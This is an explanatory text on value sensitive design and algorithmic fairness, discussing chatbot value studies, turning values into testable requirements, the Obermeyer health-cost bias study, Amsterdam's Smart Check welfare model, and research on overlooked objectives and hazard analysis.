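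The counts don't measure relevance either. Bednar and Spiekermann treated every idea about a value as potentially relevant and had no independent record of which ones would matter in use. They also point out that environmental values made up only 1.1 per cent of the ideas in the ethical analyses. The only such value was a greener city thanks to bike couriers, and nobody working on the teddy bear brought up electronic waste. Environmental sustainability is on *Value Sensitive Design*'s list, so the students would have been reminded of it if they had checked, but the list would not have led them to courage or patience.

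A team may also identify a value and then not act on it. In her dissertation, Bednar reports that participants stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves.

### What larger samples can and can't add

AI companies can study values across far more conversations than interviewers could conduct. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic started with 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025. They removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210. They then used Claude to identify the values that its responses expressed, which produced a list of 3,307.

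Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common values Claude expressed, which is unsurprising because its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. Many other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to appeal to healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and to historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. A short list drawn up in advance would probably have missed this variation.

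The sample was limited to people who used the free or Pro version of Claude that week. It left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people the conversations were about, such as a user's former partner. The study recorded the values Claude expressed, which partly reflect its training and are weak evidence of whether people would endorse them. Most importantly for the relevancy problem, Huang, Durmus and colleagues could count only values that appeared, so any value Claude neglected in every conversation would be missing from the 3,307.

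Companies have also asked the public directly. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for Claude. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and its document included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities.

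These participants could raise considerations that the company had missed, which is the main advantage over a survey with fixed questions. However, the organisers supplied the first statements and removed some contributions, including ones they judged irrelevant. The participants were all in one country, although Claude's users are not. Participants also voted on general statements without seeing how a model trained on those statements would behave.

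For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from around the world compare possible responses from its models, and checked their preferences against its Model Spec, a document that describes how the models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in some places where they didn't. Judging actual responses is easier than judging abstract principles, but participants can react only to the issues that the chosen prompts raise.

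A sample of 1,000 is also small if the people at risk are rare. Suppose one person in 500 rents a room without permission. A random sample of 1,000 will contain two such lodgers on average, and has about a one in seven chance of containing none. Even if two take part, their votes will hardly affect the totals. A designer who already knows about the lodgers would learn more by interviewing five of them.

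### From a value to a testable requirement

Engineers can't build or test for a value such as privacy until someone turns it into concrete requirements. Friedman and colleagues list this step among the issues that value sensitive design has yet to address fully. The most widely used scheme for it comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). He arranges the design's aims in a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. A *norm* here is any prescription or restriction that a value gives rise to. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that the hens have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area per hen.

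Designers can work through the hierarchy in both directions. Going down, they specify what a value requires in the particular setting. Going up, they ask what each requirement is for, and whether meeting all the requirements would count as respecting the value. Both directions take judgement rather than deduction. For example, animal welfare doesn't logically imply a particular number of square centimetres, so someone has to defend the number chosen.

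A team building an app in which women record their menstrual cycles, symptoms and sex lives might choose privacy as one of its values. To turn privacy into a requirement, the team has to answer at least six questions, each of which calls for a judgement about what is relevant.

| Question | This team's answer | What another team could answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does privacy mean? | Control over who learns things about you | Being left alone, so reminders are the main concern |
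| Whose privacy? | The user's | Also her partner's, since she records sex |
| Private from whom? | Other companies, such as advertisers | A partner who picks up her phone, or the police |
| Which information? | Whatever she enters | Also that she has the app and when she opens it |
| When may others have it? | When she has agreed to that recipient | Never |
| What counts as passing the test? | No contact with outside servers | Contact is fine if it carries no entries |

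The first five answers give the norm that no other company learns what a user has entered unless she has agreed to share it with that company. With the sixth, the team can write a requirement: *while sharing is off, the app contacts only the company's servers.* A tester installs the app on a new phone, leaves sharing off, enters a made-up record in every field, opens every screen and logs all network traffic for 24 hours. The app fails if the log contains traffic with any other server.

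This test is stricter than the norm because it also forbids harmless contact, such as downloading a font. The team may prefer it because a tester can apply it without decoding what the app sends. The team in the last column would have to decide how to recognise an entry that the app has scrambled or included in a crash report.

If the app passes, the team goes back up the hierarchy and checks whether the app satisfies the norm. It may not, because the company could receive the entries on its own server and sell them from there, which no log from the phone would show. So the team adds a second requirement, that the phone encrypt every entry with a key that never leaves it. This raises a new concern, since a user who loses her phone will also lose years of medical records.

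Neither requirement protects a woman whose partner reads her phone. If the team had answered the third question differently, it would have specified a separate passcode and reminders that don't mention what the app is for. Either way, the team could truthfully say that it had designed for privacy and tested it. A team should therefore keep the table with the requirements, so that anyone who notices a missing case can see which answer to challenge.

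Some requirements also change what the system has to represent. *Value Sensitive Design* describes UrbanSim, a simulation that helps planners and residents compare plans for land use and transport. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, and the developers needed a more detailed map to simulate walking than to simulate cars alone. If they had first settled on a map suited only to cars, they could not have answered those residents' questions.

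### When people disagree about what counts

Disagreements about whether a consideration should count at all are harder to settle than disagreements about how much it matters. At the housing association, some managers may want to put tenants who pay their rent on time ahead of tenants in arrears, while others think rent is irrelevant to how soon a leak is fixed.

Even a very small weight for arrears can determine the order of equally severe repairs. Suppose staff score each repair from 1 to 5 for severity, and the software adds 0.01 if the tenant is up to date with the rent. If 100 requests are spread evenly over the five scores, each score has 20 requests, and within each group every tenant who is up to date comes before every tenant in arrears. A weight of 0.9 would produce the same order. The managers who object to counting arrears at all can therefore accept only a weight of zero, not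 a small one as a compromise.

Before negotiating how much weight each value gets, the designer can look for a design that avoids the conflict. *Value Sensitive Design* recommends treating conflicts between values as constraints on the design rather than as either/or choices, though it acknowledges that supporting one value sometimes directly hinders another. For the woman with the new friend, the system could tell her family that she had a visitor without showing who it was. The managers who want to count arrears may have the underlying aim of getting tenants to pay on time, which the association can pursue through reminders or payment plans unconnected to repairs.

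If no such design exists, a trade-off is the natural choice when people disagree about how much weight each value should get. It suits systems with one shared resource, such as a queue for repairs, where the association has to set a single order for everyone. The designer should state the weights openly so that the people they disadvantage can object.

Another option is to offer variants, so that people who disagree can each have what they want. UrbanSim's developers committed to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left other values to the users. Residents compare plans by the measures they care about, such as how much rural land becomes urban each year or how segregated poor households are. The developers therefore don't have to decide whether property rights matter more than open space, or whether either should count. But they still choose which measures to offer, and the region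 eventually has to adopt one plan.

Variants work best when one person's choice doesn't affect anybody else. *Value Sensitive Design* mentions a study of windowless offices where a screen showed live video of a plaza outside. The display may have benefited the office workers, but it could intrude on the privacy of passers-by, especially women. Letting each worker switch her screen on or off would not protect the privacy of the people on the plaza.

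A vote gives everyone an equal say and produces a decision even if nobody changes their mind. Its weakness is that a majority can outvote the people with the most at stake. Polis has a partial remedy, which *Collective Constitutional AI* used to select statements. Leaving aside a small correction for low numbers of votes, it scores a statement by multiplying the share of each opinion group that agrees with it:

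*score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B*

Imagine 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. If 95 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B support a statement, 80 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.19. A statement that 75 per cent of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.56. The rule protects group B as long as its members vote alike often enough for the software to recognise them as a group.

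But a rule that favours agreement also excludes statements on which people disagree. Participants in the Anthropic exercise proposed both that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups to be included. A chatbot trained on the result will still get questions on which these priorities conflict, and will answer them without any guidance from the public about which should come first.

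In *value dams and flows*, one of the 14 methods that Friedman and colleagues surveyed in 2017, designers avoid a feature if even a few stakeholders strongly oppose it (a dam), and favour features that many people like (a flow). This protects small groups better than a vote does, but it also gives a veto to anyone prepared to object loudly. The dispute over arrears could produce strong objections to either ranking.

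Deliberation is slower than voting, but it suits disagreements about relevance better because they often depend on reasons or facts that one side hasn't heard. A manager who wants to count arrears may change his mind when he learns that many tenants in arrears withheld rent because nobody fixed their damp. Some people will talk more than others, though, and a tenant may not contradict her landlord in a meeting. The participants may also not agree, so the association needs to decide beforehand what happens if they don't.

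The designer can also decline to build the system. This is most reasonable when the people with the most to lose reject its purpose, or when the team can't turn the value they care about most into any requirement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some projects, such as killing machines and robots that care for the elderly, may need a fundamental ethical analysis before value sensitive design begins. Refusing has drawbacks too, because another company may build the system with less care, or the existing practice may continue. If the association drops its software, staff will go on ranking repairs by hand, perhaps according to who phones most often. A narrower system might be better than either. The software could sort requests by trade and send them to the plumber or the electrician, while staff decide on the order and have to explain it to any tenant who asks.

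## Choosing the goal, the data and the features

To build a system that meets a requirement such as "repair the most urgent problems first", engineers must still choose what the model predicts, whose records it learns from, which variables it receives and what sort of patterns it can represent. These choices determine what the system can treat as relevant, and a team can make them without noticing. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness handbook* describes model development as "a series of small, often implicit decisions" that affect the scale and scope of a system's impacts.

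In Kuilman and colleagues' terms, the model's goal is what it predicts, its context is the records and variables, and the type of model largely determines salience.

### How each error shows

Suppose the housing association's software makes families with a newborn baby in a damp home wait too long for repairs. An error in the goal, the data or the features could cause this.

| Part | What the team got wrong | What testers would see |
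|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model predicts how often a tenant will phone about a repair, and new parents have no time to phone | High accuracy, because the test data count phone calls too |
| Context | The records come from blocks where few families live | High accuracy in those blocks and lower accuracy elsewhere |
| Salience | The model adds points for damp and points for a baby, so it can't represent that the combination is dangerous | Errors for this combination that persist however many records the team adds |

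Kuilman and colleagues consider salience the hardest part to disentangle in machine learning. But a wrong goal may be harder to notice, because the usual tests compare the model's predictions with the same proxy it learned to predict. Kuilman and colleagues therefore want designers to measure accuracy only after settling the goal, the data and the salience.

The family can't tell why it waited. To find the cause, the team could change one part at a time and see whether such families move up the queue, but a change in one part can hide an error in another. For example, giving extra points to homes with babies would move the family up even though the model still predicts phone calls. The team also needs to measure urgency independently of the model's data, for instance by having surveyors inspect a random sample of homes.

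Test results also depend on how the team divides its records. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes a model whose developers suspected their test records were distorting the results. They shuffled old and new cases together before dividing them into training and test sets. The average gap between groups in false alarms, measured as a ratio, fell from 0.40 to 0.16, and the model performed as well as before.

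### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) identified a wrong goal in the kind of software that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The software in the study ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost in the coming year. Its developers had left race out of the variables. At the hospital in the study, staff automatically considered the top 3 per cent for the extra-care programme.

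Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but cost was a poor proxy for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. Removing the disparity in illness at the cutoff would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

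They then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent for avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent for the number of active chronic illnesses. The records and variables could therefore support a much better goal.

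The software's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the developer changed the target to combine predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The number of diagnosed illnesses is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which showed the same pattern. With this independent evidence of illness, they could tell that the goal was the problem, which a team with only billing records could not have detected.

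After the study appeared, New York State's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, telling it to stop using the software unless it could show that there was no racially disparate impact. A 2021 playbook by Obermeyer and others advises health organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what their software predicts. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost model did not use race as a variable, so a search for that variable would not have identified it.

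### The people around the model

A team can choose a good target and still define its problem too narrowly. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019) call this the *framing trap*, in which a team wants a system to be fair but models only part of what determines its fairness.

Courts in parts of the United States use scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A developer who frames the problem most narrowly checks only whether the scores match the records. One who frames it more widely also asks whether the records are fair, since they contain arrests rather than crimes. Neither check covers how judges use the scores. If judges follow high scores for Black defendants but overrule them for white defendants, detention will be unequal even if the scores are equally accurate for both groups. To find this out, the developer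 has to study judges' decisions.

Kuilman and colleagues' three parts barely cover this step. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) includes it in a scheme of three terms. *Featurization* is a system's capacity to represent its environment, *optimization* concerns how designers define doing the task well, and *integration* is the capacity of users, managers, regulators and other stakeholders to oversee the system and deal with how it performs in practice. Drawing on safety engineering, Dobbe and colleagues treat safety and fairness as arising from the interaction of all the components, including people and procedures, so inspecting the model alone can't establish either.

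Selbst and colleagues' advice is difficult to follow fully. Judges respond to prosecutors, who respond to the police, and a team that tries to model them all will face the relevancy problem again on a larger scale. A reasonable minimum is to include anyone who acts on the system's output in ways that affect other people.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care over its choices when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city gave code and data to reporters from MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The most detailed account is MIT Technology Review's, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

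Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year a national scandal came to light. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to investigators and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it sent.

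According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Amsterdam aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay back the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

However, the model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy" rather than predicting debt, and the city took its examples from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Smart Check therefore learned to reproduce the judgements of earlier staff. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted,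 warns that if caseworkers made more mistakes with one ethnic group, a model can wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud.

The chosen records were also unrepresentative. All 3,400 investigations concerned people whom somebody had already picked out, and the city had labelled more than half of them investigation worthy. In practice, caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model that works well on the first population can work badly on the second. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others. If half of 1,000 applications are worth investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 are, it makes 42 correct flags and 279 wrong ones.

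The city could have investigated a random sample of applicants to get better records. That would have meant intrusive checks on many people who had done nothing suspicious, which the project was supposed to reduce.

The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, previous applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates a separate contribution for each variable, and sometimes for pairs of variables, and adds them up. Staff can see how much each variable raised someone's score. But the address variable records only how many addresses a person has, not why, so someone who hides income and someone who has fled a violent partner may have the same value.

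### What the Participation Council objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council received an in-depth presentation in late 2021 on the model's purpose, data and effect on the department's work.

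In March 2022, after further meetings, the Council advised the city to stop. Its members argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. They also thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and they objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, but they continued the project. The city's page describes this as a success for participation because the Council identified specific variables that could contribute to discrimination. The Council's main advice, however, concerned the goal. It advised against building the system, and the city used its advice only to improve the features.

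Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that anything could have persuaded the Council. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. But other benefit recipients may share the Council's view. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of recipients' opinions about AI in welfare decisions found that even a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected its use.

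### Choosing a measure of fairness

After training the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four possible measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
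|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Kuilman and colleagues point out that people who demand a "fair" system may mean incompatible things by the word.

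The city chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry an equal burden of unjustified investigations. It considered the last measure too focused on efficiency. The choice was defensible, since unjustified investigations are what hurt people, but the city could have met this standard perfectly while non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating remained about a third more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts. About 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the table were not worth investigating, compared with 53 per cent of the Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 13.70 per cent of each group, it would therefore have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

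By the city's measure, the first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

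### Reweighting the records

The team tried to correct the model by giving some training records more weight than others. Among applications labelled investigation worthy, it increased the weight of those from people with a Western nationality and reduced the weight of those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining applications. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and the investigation-worthy label, including any indirect link through permitted variables such as addresses.

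On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that reweighting widened this gap. The difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. When groups differ in how often their applications are worth investigating, a model that makes errors can't generally equalise all of these measures at once, but a more accurate model can reduce several of the gaps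 together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting adds no information that would help the model tell applicants apart. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a researcher who worked on fair algorithms in consultation with Amsterdam's city executive concluded that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

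Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised a different objection. A model can treat nationalities equally and sexes equally and still be unfair to people in a particular combination of groups. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 migrant women, 10 migrant men, 10 Dutch women and 20 Dutch men. That is 30 migrants and 30 Dutch people, and 30 women and 30 men, so both tests show equality, although a migrant woman is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a migrant man. Testing that combination would reveal the problem, but de Zwart argued that another such bias might involve postcodes as well, and that these biases are hard to detect.

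### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. A flag could now lead to an investigation, although an employee first checked whether one was worthwhile. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

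Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging, a risk score of 0.56, was too low. That is consistent with the unusually high share of suspicious cases in the training records. The city could easily have raised the threshold. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for the reversed bias.

Some of that reversal could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. With a higher rate of wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation. On its page, the city describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, which is consistent with this.

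According to the same page, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and false positives fell. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that investigations increased while the chance that one was justified barely changed, since together these imply more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' version is easier to check because it has published its data and code, but it relied on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

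De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is less than three months of the projected savings, which helps explain why the experiment looked worthwhile.

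### Unknown, or known and set aside

The city knew about most of what went wrong, or could have found it out, before the pilot:

| Consideration | Who knew, or could have known | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Age as a risk factor | The Participation Council objected in March 2022 | Removed it |
| Whether to screen every applicant this way | The Participation Council and de Zwart objected | Went ahead with the pilot |
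| Bias in past investigations | The city tested its own caseworkers | Reweighted the records for nationality |
| Wrongful flags against parents | An earlier Amsterdam scorecard had treated parenthood as a risk factor | Didn't test for it |
| The reversed bias | Nobody before the pilot | Stopped |

Parenthood is the clearest omission. A city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not". The city could have known from its own old scorecard that parenthood mattered. Members of the Participation Council could also have suggested the test. One long-standing member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. But the city first presented its plan to the council in late 2021, about two years after the design began, and the members stopped taking part about six months later.

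The reversed bias was a surprise, but the city dealt with it better than with the other problems, because it had decided beforehand what to measure and was willing to stop. The objection to screening every applicant was the only one that no test could have settled. Someone had to decide whether the possible benefit justified the intrusion, and the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said that she and her colleagues were being informed rather than asked. She thought the city's many protocols obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified.

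Loek Berkers, a data scientist on Smart Check, points out that when the city stopped the project, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant who also worked on the project, asks why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people, and notes that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. They are right that the system should be compared with the existing process, and that without Smart Check the city would probably never have measured that process's bias. But the Participation Council wasn't defending the existing process, which Van der Vliet says its members had always called discriminatory.

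Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now says that Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate applicants again, and that starting with one of the most complicated systems was perhaps unfortunate. The city will also have to find other people to consult, because Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) repealed the ordinance that established the Participation Council.

The critics thought the mistake came before any choice of data or features. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances and the distrust that recipients face. Hilde Weerts similarly suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing fraud might be better than optimising a system to detect it.

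De Zwart asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Engineers could use much the same techniques, but the new goal would change which records they need. The welfare department's files on past applications and investigations were enough to train Smart Check, but they would leave out many of the people the new system is meant to find.

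## Checking for omissions and deciding when to stop

By this stage a designer has listed the people affected, the values at stake and the variables to use, and she needs to find out what is missing. Rereading the lists is a poor way to do this. In experiments, people shown an incomplete list barely allowed for the gaps, and people who wrote their own lists left out about half of what mattered to them.

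### Gaps in a list someone else wrote

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort all the ways a system can fail into branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

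Some participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Their instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had allowed for the gap, they would have moved the missing share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how much they put there, next to the share implied by the answers of people who saw the full tree:

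| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students with the full tree had assigned 7.8 per cent to "other", so the students in the top row moved only 6 of the 39 missing percentage points to "other". The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved 16 of 38. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as laypeople, which is a little harsh. A later comparison, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. Some participants may also have counted a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a faulty starter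 under "battery".

In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall estimate of the chance that a car would fail to start. This should worry designers more, because it means that leaving risks off a list can make a system look safer.

### Gaps in a list people write themselves

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

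| Decision | Participants | Objectives they had listed | Objectives they recognised only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students asked about internships were choosing one at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed more than half of their objectives. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. The executives ranked their objectives a week later, and 35 per cent of them had not listed the one they ranked highest.

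People may tick almost any objective that sounds sensible, which would overstate how many they had forgotten. To check whether the internship students were paying attention, Bond and colleagues included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which received an importance rating of only 2.9. But they added it after the students had finished ticking, so it doesn't show whether the students would have ticked it. The method can also understate how many objectives students forgot, because they were generous in matching what they had written to the master list. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same thing as making networking contacts. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the forgotten objectives led to worse decisions.

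### What helps people remember more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and the researchers then tried six ways of getting them to add more.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
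| The same, with a warning that people usually miss over half | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, and four categories to think about | 3.56 | 81% |

Most teams end a meeting with a request to review the list, but four out of five students who got only this request added nothing. When students also got the warning, at least four out of five added objectives, and they rated these as important as their original ones.

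Seeing examples first may cause people to miss more objectives. In another of the experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. The samples probably kept their attention on similar objectives. A team should therefore write its own list before it looks at a standard checklist or anyone else's list.

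### From individuals to teams

Design teams could omit more than these students did. The students were listing their own objectives, so they already had the knowledge they needed, whereas a designer has to list what matters to other people. But a team can also pool its members' ideas, which could reduce omissions.

Bond and colleagues' 2008 article includes a case that shows how much pooling helps. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software for about an hour each on what the company should aim for, sent each a written list to correct, and combined the answers into 39 objectives. The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but each had named only 14 of the 39 on average. From the record of who named what, one can calculate how many objectives a smaller group, chosen at random from the 12, would have covered:

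| Executives asked | Average number of the 39 objectives covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 36% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 58% |
| 3 | 28.0 | 72% |
| 4 | 31.4 | 80% |
| 6 | 35.2 | 90% |
| 12 | 39 | 100% |

Asking a second and a third person adds a lot, so a team of three or four who make separate lists will do much better than one designer. But the 100 per cent in the last row is true by definition, because the full list contains only what at least one of the 12 people said. All 12 were executives of the same company, and only one of them named any objective concerning society, although society was among the topics Keeney had prepared. A design team drawn from one profession is likely to have similar gaps in its list, which is serious when the people it overlooks are outside the organisation.

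Pooling also depends on people first working separately. In their 2010 article, Bond and colleagues advise each member to write a list alone, try to double its length, and only then discuss it with the others, taking turns to contribute one item at a time. If discussion comes first, members tend to follow the ideas they hear and lose their own.

### Four checks

The easiest check is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The housing association's project manager would ask her team to imagine that it is a year after release and the repairs software has failed badly. Each member would spend a few minutes writing down possible reasons, and then they would take turns reading them out. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Going by the students' results, the manager should also ask for a specific number of reasons.

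The considerations that come to mind most easily are not always the most important. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. The housing team may likewise think of a ceiling collapse that would make the front page and forget the tenants who breathe in mould for three winters.

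*Hazard analysis* relies less on what people happen to think of. In one version, system-theoretic process analysis, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, a team lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It then takes every control action and asks four questions about it. The housing team could do this for the action of moving a repair to the top of the queue:

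| Could harm result if the action... | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| doesn't happen? | Damp in a baby's room stays halfway down the queue |
| happens? | A dripping tap displaces a broken boiler |
| happens too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The plasterer comes before the plumber has stopped the leak |
| stops too soon or goes on too long? | The request disappears after a visit that fixed nothing |

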